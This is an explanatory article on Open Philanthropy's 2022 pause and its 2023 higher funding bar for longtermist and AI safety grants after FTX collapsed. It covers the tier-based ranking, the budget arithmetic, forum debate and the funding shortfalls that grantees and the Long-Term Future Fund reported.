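# Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar for longtermist and AI safety grants, set in 2023

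## Why Open Philanthropy paused longtermist grants in November 2022

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ways to give money away and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $4 billion since 2014.

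Good Ventures supplied most of that money. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as the foundation's "outsourced staff", as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* puts it. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna controlled the money, so Open Philanthropy could plan to spend less when their fortune shrank.

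In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran two portfolios. According to Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023), roughly 70% of all its funding up to then had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing, which included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. The rest had gone to longtermist grantmaking, which is based on the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a moral priority. The longtermist portfolio had three programmes: risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The pause on longtermist grants therefore also applied to AI safety grants.

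For most of 2022 these fields had another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to *Announcing the Future Fund*, it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and could in principle give away $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022). Of these, 76 were for work on AI and came to $20 million. Of the 262, 119 were for less than $50,000, including summer stipends for students and salaries for people moving into AI safety research.

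FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and in their letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. The same day Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, posted *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would raise its funding bar for longtermist grants and would pause most new ones until it knew how high the new bar should be.

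### What a funding bar is

A funding bar is the lowest value for money at which a funder will make a grant. The marginal grant is the one that just clears the bar.

The bar can move even if every project stays the same. Suppose a funder has $10 million and 20 possible projects that cost $1 million each. It scores the projects by how much good they would do, from 20 for the best down to 1 for the worst. The funder pays for the ten best, the last of which scores 11, so the bar is 11.

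Now another funder closes, and its ten projects, which cost the same and score 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1, join the list. The first funder can still pay for ten projects, but the lowest score among the best ten is now 14. Three of the added projects get funded, and three of the funder's own (those scoring 13, 12 and 11) drop out. Then the stock market falls and the budget shrinks to $6 million, which raises the bar to 17.

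| Invented example | Budget | Projects on the list | Projects funded | Share funded | Bar (lowest funded score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | 20 | 10 | 50% | 11 |
| Another funder's projects arrive | $10 million | 30 | 10 | 33% | 14 |
| The budget falls as well | $6 million | 30 | 6 | 20% | 17 |

Raising the funding bar rules out more grants when many projects are close to it. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, thought that global health projects were clustered near the bar, so a slight rise would push many of them below it. In Berger's view, longtermist projects were more spread out, with some very far above the bar and others very far below.

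The table greatly simplifies real grantmaking. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy had no exact formula for its longtermist bar, only general guidance for its grantmakers on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. That guidance now needed rewriting, and he did not yet know whether the new version would hurt many projects or relatively few.

### Why the bar had to rise

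Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Karnofsky wrote that if the FTX Foundation stopped funding projects, Open Philanthropy would have many more to choose between and would have to fund a lower percentage of them. It might also give less to projects it would once have supported generously.

The Future Fund had granted $132 million by June, but its collapse removed far more expected funding than that. Open Philanthropy had been predicting that the fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger later called very wrong in hindsight. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropic money for these fields fell by more than half.

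Berger also explained that where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic. If total funding is F and the good it does is k × ln(F), with k a constant, then one more dollar does k/F of good. If F halves, the extra dollar does twice as much good. So a drop of more than half in expected funding should make the marginal grant more than twice as cost-effective, provided that funders pick the better projects first. This is a rule of thumb, and nobody had measured it for AI safety.

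Open Philanthropy's own available assets also fell by roughly half over 2022, according to Berger, much of it because of the fall in Meta's stock price, to which Moskovitz was heavily exposed as a co-founder of Facebook. About half of the loss had been recovered by March 2024. Karnofsky had written that public estimates of the couple's wealth substantially understated what was available, partly because they left out money already inside foundations, and that Meta made up less of the portfolio than some people seemed to assume. He gave no total of his own. Fortune (2022), for instance, put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion a few days after Karnofsky's post, while a commenter pointed out that Good Ventures alone had held more than $3 billion in June 2020, according to its public filings.

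Market conditions had already forced Open Philanthropy to adjust its bar for global health grants in the middle of 2022. It gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million that year instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned, according to Berger's review of 2022. It had not made a similar change to longtermist grantmaking, because until then a lack of good projects had limited that work more than a lack of money.

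Karnofsky also cited the growth of the longtermist community and the rising rate of spending as reasons for a higher bar, and he expected both trends to continue. Berger later reported that grants in this portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the programme staff only doubled. He estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, which would double it in less than two years. With a flat budget, Open Philanthropy would have to turn down a growing share of those projects.

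Open Philanthropy would probably have had to raise the bar even if FTX had been an honest and solvent company. FTX's collapse made the increase larger and much more sudden.

### What the pause covered

The pause applied to most new funding commitments in the three longtermist programmes. Karnofsky hoped it would last about a month and expected that many applicants who had to wait would still get their money within three months. It ended in January 2023, when he announced the new bar.

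Several kinds of payment carried on:

- Open Philanthropy would honour the commitments it had already made.
- It would provide money where a gap would cause costly disruption to its core grantees.
- It would still make some new grants, mostly where the matter was urgent and the project seemed highly likely to clear any new bar. Small grants were the likeliest to qualify.

Calls for applications stayed open, but in most cases staff stopped evaluating submissions. Karnofsky anticipated no immediate change to global health grants. He also repeated that Open Philanthropy expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist areas over the coming decades.

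In mid-November, Open Philanthropy separately invited applications from Future Fund grantees whose work fell within its three longtermist areas. They could apply if some or all of their promised money had never arrived, or if the collapse had hurt them in another way, for example because they had been expecting a share of someone else's grant. They could also apply if they had received their money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors. A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes reclaim payments made before the collapse, and several grantees were afraid to spend what they had. One asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee to cover such claims. A staff member replied that it did not expect to offer a guarantee, but encouraged people with that worry to apply anyway.

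The form was short, and one applicant reported that it told people to attach their old FTX application and write nothing new. But Open Philanthropy said that it would hold these requests to the same bar as other longtermist applications, a bar that was about to rise, and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It would, however, count the benefits of stability and continuity in a project's favour. It aimed to answer non-urgent requests within six weeks, though borderline cases might take longer. It also asked other donors to come forward if there was a serious chance that they would give more than $250,000.

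### The argument over FTX's abandoned projects

Readers of Karnofsky's post disagreed about whether a higher bar was the right response. A commenter named Jakob argued that Open Philanthropy should instead raise its longtermist spending significantly for about a year. He said that Open Philanthropy had long described its spending as limited by a shortage of good projects ready to start, and that now there were plenty. These projects had begun work, and people Open Philanthropy trusted had already checked them, so they would need less of its staff's time. He also thought the community should act as an insurer of last resort. If founders lost everything overnight, some would leave or become less ambitious, and the next generation of founders would see this happen.

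James Ozden replied that a grant from FTX was weak evidence that a project would clear the new bar, because the Future Fund had chosen its projects when money was abundant and its own bar had presumably been lower. He also warned against treating new grants as bridge funding, since with technology stocks down and a recession expected, the next funder might never appear. He suggested exit grants of about three months to give people time to find other work. He thought keeping weaker projects alive for another year or more would be a poor use of the money.

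The Future Fund's own account of its methods supports much of what Ozden said, at least for AI. Sixty of its 76 AI grants up to June came from regrantors. These were outsiders, more than 100 in all, to whom the fund had given budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Beckstead and colleagues explained that the fund approved regrantors' choices by default, usually within 72 hours, and checked mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest. They thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor, but that was by the standards of a fund with the prospect of a billion dollars. Jakob's point about prior checking fits the fund's open call better, where it accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications.

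FTX's huge commitments had also led Open Philanthropy to lower its own bar, because they made resources look plentiful. Berger gave the example of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped buy during that period. The grant would not have met the bar after FTX collapsed, but he did not think this alone made it a mistake, since funders with no such grants "weren't spending aggressively enough before".

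Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Jakob said in a later reply that with the same people and ideas but less money, each remaining dollar should do unusually much good. That is true, and it means the bar has gone up. In the invented example, the last dollar used to buy a project with a score of 11 and now buys one with a score of 17. Michael Dickens, another commenter, therefore thought that everyone was right, because there were more good projects to fund and Open Philanthropy still should not fund them all.

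Suppose the funder in the example sets its bar at 17 this year and expects it to return to 14 next year. It will then reject a project scoring 16 now and fund one scoring 14 a year later, which is a waste. It would do better to bring some spending forward until the two years' bars are equal. Jakob made this argument using the martingale, a term from probability theory for a quantity whose best forecast is always its present value. A funder that can foresee its bar falling should lower it now. But he conceded that a large, unexpected loss still has to raise the bar somewhat, because it leaves less money for every future year.

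Spending more for a year therefore made sense only if new money was coming. The commenter Denkenberger thought it might be, and argued that if effective altruism kept producing billionaires, funders could justify maintaining or even exceeding the 2022 rate of spending. In November 2022 this was only a hope, because the community's newest billionaire had just turned out to be a fraud and its other main source of money had lost about half its value.

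The case for helping organisations that had lost funding was stronger, and it did not depend on any forecast about donors. Zachary Rudolph urged Open Philanthropy to quickly review the organisations that had relied on the Future Fund for most of their income, and to rescue the most promising before their staff took other jobs. Later funding may not bring a team back together once its members have left. Open Philanthropy's promise to give weight to continuity partly addressed this concern, and Berger later wrote that it had helped some of the affected organisations.

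Will Aldred asked whether Open Philanthropy should move some of its global health funds to longtermist work, now that the balance between the two had shifted so far. Forum readers were almost evenly split, with agreement with his comment at minus one after 50 votes. Open Philanthropy began an internal review of how it divided funds between its portfolios at the end of 2022.

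## How the new bar was set and announced in January 2023

Karnofsky announced the new bar on 30 January 2023 in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had already been using it for about a month, because the post took extra time to write. He called the work of setting the bar "a very messy, pragmatic exercise". It was meant to give staff quick guidance and arrive at a sustainable level of spending.

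### Ranking the old grants

Staff started with nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants. Karnofsky merged these rankings into one list, mostly deferring to the leads but using some of his own judgement. The list also included a number of grants from FTX-affiliated funders to projects that now needed money from elsewhere. The rankers relied on intuition and rough estimates of impact.

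Rankers were told to place one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. This is nearly the same as ranking by impact per dollar, but the results can differ when grants differ in size. Suppose a $10 million grant does 9 units of good per dollar and a $100,000 grant does 10. A funder that could make only one would choose the large grant, which does 90 million units of good against 1 million, but a funder filling a fixed budget should rank the small grant first because it does more good per dollar. Karnofsky at first defended the one-grant rule for cases like this. After a discussion with Bastian Stern, he decided that impact per dollar was better, and he suspected that most rankers had used it anyway because the instructions were vague.

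Some grants appeared on the list as separate tranches. The first $1 million for a project might rank much higher than the next $1 million, because extra money tends to achieve less once a project has the essentials.

Once the list was in order, staff could see which grants any given budget would have covered. They divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and worked out the cost of funding everything down to tier 2, then down to tier 3, and so on. They compared these costs with what Open Philanthropy could afford each year and, "with a heavy dose of intuition", agreed on a rule.

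| Place on the list | Share of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist dollars | Rule for new grants |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | 40% | Fund |
| Tier 5 | 30% | Fund under some conditions |
| Below tier 5 | 30% | Do not fund |

A tier 5 grant should not take too much staff time to investigate. Grantmakers also had to avoid implying a very long commitment, because Open Philanthropy might stop funding tier 5 if the number of good projects kept growing. Under these conditions, between 40% and 70% of past spending, excluding the FTX grants, would have qualified. Karnofsky offered the midpoint, 55%, as a reasonable single figure, and added that the other 45% had not been bad grants.

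The cutoff for tier 4 was not published. Karnofsky said he could give little public detail because the bar referred to particular grants. Investigators had to judge whether a new project was at least as good value as the weakest tier 4 grants they knew.

### What Open Philanthropy could afford

For the budget, staff estimated how much annual spending would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. Suppose a funder earns a real return r (the return after inflation) and spends the same amount at the end of each year for N years. The money lasts exactly N years if the starting capital equals the sum of all the payments, each discounted by the return it earns while it waits. The yearly payment, as a share of starting capital, is then:

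share = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

Karnofsky assumed a 5% return. Over 20 years, 1.05^−20 is about 0.377, so the share spent each year is 0.05 / 0.623, or 8.0%. Over 50 years it is 0.05 / 0.913, or 5.5%. Planning for 50 years instead of 20 cuts annual spending by just under a third, which is why he thought the choice mattered little. This share rises quickly as the period drops below 20 years.

| Years until the money runs out | Share of starting capital spent each year | Yearly spending from $1 billion |
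|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million |
| 20 | 8.0% | $80 million |
| 10 | 13.0% | $130 million |
| 5 | 23.1% | $231 million |

Staff also assumed that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money would go to longtermist work. The share up to the end of 2022 had been about 30%, but Karnofsky considered the assumption conservative because a review then under way might set the share above 50%. The assumed share affected the budget more than the spending pace did. Raising the share from 30% to 50% increases the budget by two-thirds, while moving from a 50-year pace to a 20-year pace increases it by a little under half.

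Karnofsky wrote that spending under the new policy could roughly double before it would be on course to exhaust the capital in about 20 years. He did not publish the current rate, but his remark implies about 4% a year, half the 8% that would exhaust the capital in that time. If this inference is right, spending was below the 5% return he assumed, so the longtermist capital would have kept growing slowly, and Open Philanthropy had set a stricter bar than even a 50-year budget required. This left room for spending to grow with the supply of good projects.

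Growth in that supply also explains how Karnofsky could expect total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise when only about 55% of the old grants would still qualify. New projects could replace the ones that dropped out. To keep spending level, the supply of projects above the bar had to grow by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. That would take about a year and a half at Berger's estimated growth rate of 50% a year, and the projects FTX abandoned had already added to the supply. By March 2024, however, Berger had preliminary evidence that the growth was slowing.

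### Why the bar had no number

Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, Open Philanthropy should estimate how much good each grant does per dollar, perhaps by how much it reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe (one that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). It should do the same for grants it has not yet seen. It could then find the weakest grant it would ever want to make and fund everything better than that.

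He had tried this and had seen others try, but none had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to act on when they conflicted with his less formal methods. He did not think the approach was hopeless, but doing it well would take far more time, and he preferred that staff spend that time finding and assessing grants.

A ranking is much easier to produce, because a grantmaker can judge one project better than another without knowing how good either is. But a grantmaker can't tell from a ranking whether the last grant funded this year is better than one the same money could fund in ten years. Open Philanthropy had to judge that when it set the budget, using rough assumptions about the future. Karnofsky assumed that the number of good projects would grow faster than capital for a few years and then at about the same rate. In the long run, he wanted to be on track to spend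 the capital within about 20 years, and he hoped that other funders would have arrived by then.

Open Philanthropy did set a numerical bar for its global health grants, measured in multiples of the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A grant at 1,000x does as much good per dollar as giving that person $1,000. In 2019 Open Philanthropy raised the bar from 100x to roughly 1,000x, its estimate of what further money would achieve at the charities GiveWell recommended. The bar was 1,100x to 1,200x by July 2022, and Open Philanthropy raised it to slightly over 2,000x in 2023. Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a grant now had to save a year of healthy life for about $50, down from about $87.

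Like the longtermist rise, this one was partly due to a fall in assets. Open Philanthropy had also started new global health programmes, such as one on air quality in South Asia, and through them had found better grants that competed with the old ones. The bar came back down to about 1,000x in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

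Open Philanthropy did not use its bar to decide every grant, even in global health, where the bar was a number. About 75% of the 2024 spending it projected for its own global health programmes came from budgets it had already promised to programme officers. It expected its leaders to think that some individual grants fell below the bar. The bar mattered more in deciding whether to start new programmes.

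Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked how much the longtermist bar had risen in expected value, and whether the marginal grant now did two or three times as much good. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that he had no good answer, and that he had chosen a ranking largely because such estimates were hard to make. Berger's later rule of thumb comes closest to an answer, and it implies that the bar more than doubled.

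### What 55% meant for an applicant

The 55% figure was a share of dollars, though an applicant might easily have read it as a chance of success. Haydn Belfield reconstructed the list of grants from Open Philanthropy's public grants database and showed how unevenly those dollars were spread. He counted 142 longtermist grants since the beginning of July 2021, worth about $235 million. The smallest was $2,400. The ten largest totaled $129 million, including $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

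By coincidence, those ten grants make up 55% of the money. If they alone had cleared the new bar, 55% of the dollars but only 7% of the grants would have qualified. If seven of the ten had failed and every other grant had passed, 95% of the grants would have qualified, with nearly the same share of the dollars. The actual share of grants was surely somewhere in between, especially as staff had ranked parts of some grants separately, but it can't be worked out from Karnofsky's figure.

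The list also contained only successful applications. People applying in 2023 were competing with all other applicants, including many whom Open Philanthropy would have rejected even under the old bar. Belfield took the new bar to mean that a new project would have to beat the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. That is about right if "average" means the middle of the list by dollars, since 45% of the past money fell below the bar.

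Rubi J. Hudson asked whether the change had affected individuals and organisations equally. Karnofsky answered three other commenters in March but did not reply to this question in the thread. His percentages are of little use here because grants to individuals are usually small and have little effect on a total measured in dollars. The tier 5 condition about staff time may have disadvantaged individuals, since a $20,000 grant takes more checking per dollar than a $2 million one. That is a guess, and a small grant can also be quick to approve.

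A commenter named Rockwell asked whether to expect a wave of projects losing their funding. Karnofsky expected more discontinuations than usual but said that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan. He still encouraged people to apply if they were unsure, because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their applications.

### Whether to reveal the tiers

In the most popular comment on the post, weeatquince asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole tiered list, pointing out that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were already very specific about their global health bars. The commenter had found at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, that it was harder to judge what a new biosecurity project had to beat than what a new global health charity did, and that this difficulty made founders hesitate. A public list could also help other funders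 find gaps and let outsiders criticise the rankings.

Aleks_K replied that readers would attach a tier to an organisation even though staff had ranked only one of its grants. Readers would also see only a small part of the information behind each ranking, so they might misjudge where the bar was. Weeatquince suggested removing the names and exact amounts. Another commenter, Jason, doubted that the tiers were precise enough to publish. Staff had compiled the list quickly and probably took the most care near the expected bar, so he would have treated each tier as accurate only to within one tier.

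Several heads of organisations volunteered to have their tiers made public, including Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone. Belfield thought asking everyone would be slow, because there were perhaps 100 to 120 grantees to contact and many would likely dispute their tier before agreeing. David Manheim answered that half a dozen examples would provide more than 90% of the value. But volunteers are a skewed sample. Linch, for example, offered to opt in any organisation he might found, "but only if the tier is pretty good". Jonas Vollmer, who had first proposed the opt-in and volunteered his Atlas Fellowship, withdrew the proposal a few days later because he no longer trusted the community to interpret the tiers correctly.

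Telling grantees their tiers privately would have avoided most of these problems. Sanjay and others asked for this, and Wildeford believed that grantees did not know their tiers. Some grantees would have disputed the result, which would have taken up staff time. But a grantee mainly needed to know whether its last grant would still qualify, and if Jason was right about where staff had taken the most care, the ranking was also most reliable on that question. Karnofsky did not respond to either proposal in the thread.

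### AI timelines and the pace of spending

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought that 20 to 50 years was far too slow. Many people, including Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, had come to expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) sooner than they previously had. Cirstea asked whether Open Philanthropy should at least consider spending its AI money within 5 to 10 years. At a 5% return, that would mean spending 13% to 23% of the capital a year, roughly three to six times the 4% implied by Karnofsky's remark.

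Robi Rahman agreed with Cirstea, arguing that it made no sense to fund 50 years of alignment research if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive in 20. Michael Dickens objected that the forecast Cirstea had cited used a weak definition of AGI, which AI would probably meet well before it became dangerously powerful.

Karnofsky answered in March 2023 that spending everything in under 20 years might be wrong even for a funder who expects transformative AI much sooner. The funder may want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it will be much clearer what would help. Even a 10–25% chance that transformative AI takes longer is some reason to hold money back. He conceded that faster spending would make sense if the projects below the bar were good enough, but after reviewing the lower-ranked projects he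 did not think they were.

The list only partly supports him. It could show that a rejected grant was worse than a funded one, but not that it was worse than what the same money might buy in crunch time, and the right pace depends on that second comparison. His point about the supply of projects was better supported. A ten-year pace would have roughly tripled the budget, but all the grants on Open Philanthropy's own past list, including the weakest, cost less than twice as much as those that cleared the new bar. FTX's projects could have filled some of the gap, but Open Philanthropy would still have needed many new projects or a much lower bar.

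Tristan Cook agreed with Karnofsky's reply and mentioned his own modelling. A few weeks before FTX collapsed, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, had modelled a single funder that divides its money between safety research and influence over AI developers, to find the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases, when funders were spending at most 3%.

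Cook and Corlouer's model can include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend heavily. With an alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months, the model's measure of success was 36% higher than with no alarm. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending in the years before it. The results therefore support keeping a reserve for that final period, but also spending faster than Open Philanthropy planned to.

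The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had sometimes spent no more than five minutes on a guess. The inputs also included $17 billion of Bankman-Fried's wealth and 20% annual growth in the community's money. In the model, a funder with less money saves more, and slower growth lowers the best spending rate, although even at 5% growth that rate stayed above what funders were then spending. In a rival model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with AGI close. The two models differ too much for either to show that Open Philanthropy had chosen the wrong pace.

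In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described what a crunch-time reserve might buy. More than 80% of the funder's grant money went on salaries, she said, but once AI systems could do the work better than most grantees, it might spend billions of dollars on AI labour instead. She thought the funder's grant process, in which decisions could pass through as many as four layers of staff, was unsuited to making a billion-dollar choice in a hurry. The plan could also fail if the leading AI company refused to sell access to its best models or charged too much for it. A funder could partly protect itself against high prices by owning computer chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia.

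Some useful work cannot wait for crunch time. *we need unhobbled donors*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, points out that organisations would ideally have years to build a track record and earn policymakers' trust. On that view, existing donors lose less by giving too early than too late.

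## What grantees and independent researchers reported in 2023 and early 2024

Many independent AI safety researchers relied on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives small grants to individuals and young projects and lets anyone apply. The LTFF is one of four funds under EA Funds, which pools money from individual donors and larger funders. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2024, Stephen McAleese calculated that the median AI safety grant was $25,000 at the LTFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

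### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The LTFF raised its own funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available across the field. In the fund's grant report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. That is a share of grants, so it can't be compared directly with the 45% of past dollars that fell below Open Philanthropy's bar.

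One of those grants was $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a start-up that lets people bet play money on future events. In June 2023, Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who had recommended it, was still broadly glad of the grant. But he had become less sure of its value, partly because $200,000 was "arguably much more costly" than a year earlier.

Meanwhile, applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Even with the higher bar, the fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. By 3 July it had $992,870 left, enough for about one more month, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar.

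If new applications were as good as the old ones, 72 of every 100 projects that would have won LTFF money in early 2022 would clear the new bar. With the bottom 40% of those 72 on hold, only about 43 would get their money straight away. The managers expected to make several of the held grants after raising more money, but they warned that the bar would now vary more and depend more on individual donations.

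Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022. In mid-2023 it stopped guaranteeing the fund a fixed amount and instead offered to add $2 for every $1 other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million.

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds wanted more distance from each other. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, also worked for Open Philanthropy, and she planned to step down by the end of October. In an appeal for donations, Zhang, writing under his forum name, Linch (2023), said that Open Philanthropy was partly concerned about reputational risks. EA Funds wanted small projects to be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about their future funding. Matching also made the appeal more attractive to donors. Under the old arrangement, a donor's extra dollar to the LTFF might have led Open Philanthropy to give it a dollar less.

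The appeal set out what the fund needed over six months:

| LTFF plan for six months | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants and a share of running costs | $6.2 million |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| Extra donations sought | $2.0 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on the extra donations | $2.1 million |

Open Philanthropy would stop matching donations once donors had given $1.75 million, so the last $950,000 of the target would be unmatched.

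By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch judged that it was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still use more. Spread over six months, $3.3 million is $550,000 a month, $450,000 less than the fund wanted to spend. According to McAleese, the fund granted $6.67 million in 2023, or about $560,000 a month.

The fund would have reported an even larger gap with a lower bar, because it counted only projects above the bar as worth funding.

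### The work that was waiting for money

Oliver Habryka, also an LTFF manager, wrote in the appeal that the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applicants wanted to continue research they had begun at SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors in AI alignment (work on making AI systems do what people intend). Habryka thought these applications were better than usual and too urgent to wait until December, when he expected larger funders to step in. The LTFF had given SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022, helping to fund the growth that was now bringing the fund more applications.

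Another manager, Lawrence Chan, had assessed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the LTFF was on course to fund. Both men were helping to raise money, so they had reason to stress the need. But Habryka also admitted to reservations about the fund and was unsure how much good it could do with more than about $2 million.

Bergal and colleagues listed one approved grant that the LTFF had not yet paid, $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on alignment research. The delay may have been ordinary paperwork. Habryka disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but considered the fund's grants to him among its best in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected.

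The size of Turner's grant raised the question of pay. Habryka's rule of thumb was to offer researchers about 30% less than they would earn in industry. After FTX collapsed, many good projects could no longer afford to pay what they had before. He was undecided about whether the LTFF should cut stipends sharply, which would lose it some talented people but let it support more researchers and cope better with the next shock.

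At least one researcher who lived on grants was thinking of giving up full-time research. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, the researcher reported being reasonably productive, but expected to be better suited to earning money to donate if such funding conditions continued. Useful information about the shortage was scattered across forum comments, so the researcher asked well-informed people to post regular updates and to predict how valuable future donations would be compared with direct work.

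### Signs from other funders

In July 2023, alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had become short of money within the previous month or two. For years, he had mostly heard from them that they had money left over after funding everyone they found promising. His evidence for the change was mostly word of mouth, including a report that a new funder, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could support.

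In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) invited requests for between $5,000 and $5 million, from a total budget of $5 million. About 600 applicants asked for around $150 million, so Lightspeed could meet only about 3% of the demand. Vilhelm Skoglund and Jona discussed these figures in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) and pointed out that outsiders did not know how many of the unfunded projects were good enough to fund. Lightspeed's application form was also meant to take only an hour or two, which made it easy to apply.

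The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several AI safety funders at once, received about 500 applications. Some people probably applied to both, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Lightspeed and the Nonlinear Network were among five funders that started in 2023. The others were Manifund's regranting programme ($2 million), the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund ($1 million to $1.2 million) and Meta Charity Funders ($500,000 to $1.5 million), which had no particular focus on AI. The new funders had $8.5 million to $9.7 million in total, excluding the Nonlinear Network, whose budget Skoglund and Jona could not find. Some of this money would have gone to similar work anyway. Lightspeed's main donor was Jaan Tallinn, who already provided most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the second-largest funder of AI safety after Open Philanthropy.

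In July 2023 McAleese projected that the main funders connected with effective altruism would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona thought a fall was likely but doubted it would be that large. McAleese had expected $50 million from Open Philanthropy. Skoglund and Jona counted about $36 million in its public grants from January to July and, allowing for reporting delays, expected the year's total to be closer to $60 million. Their estimate excluded Open Philanthropy's spending on growing the field.

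McAleese's updated estimate for Open Philanthropy was about $46 million, even lower than his forecast. He made the update on 2 January 2024, so it may have missed grants from late 2023 that Open Philanthropy had not yet published. The yearly totals also fluctuate because Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that cover several years. Karnofsky's forecast of flat or rising spending covered the whole longtermist portfolio, so a fall in AI safety grants would not by itself contradict it.

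While Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar, the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, more than in the previous four years combined, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

### Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy published few details about which past grants would have failed the new bar, but it named Wytham Abbey, the event space in Oxford. The original plan was to hold workshops, retreats and conferences there to avoid the cost and trouble of hiring private venues. Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures, the charity that ran the project, had agreed that Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough. Berger reported in March 2024 that it had recently done so. Effective Ventures would keep the proceeds for its running costs and other projects.

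Berger saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself when he was co-chief executive, so he did not object to the purchase. His later regret about the grant came from deciding he had overlooked the harm to other people and organisations once critics could mock the building as an "effective altruist castle", and had little to do with the bar.

Wytham Abbey is unusual because there was a building to sell. Most grantees spend their money on salaries, which a funder can't recover when it raises its bar, so it can only turn down renewals and new applications.

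### How much the higher bar explains

The higher bar was only one reason that researchers found money harder to get, and probably not the largest.

Rough figures suggest that AI safety lost more money directly from FTX's collapse than from Open Philanthropy's reduced spending. McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, though some of those grants may never have been paid in full. An estimate posted in 2023 put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022 at more than $70 million, so a drop to $46 million would be a cut of about $25 million. The Future Fund had also made many small grants to individuals, who were the most likely to turn to the LTFF when the Future Fund closed.

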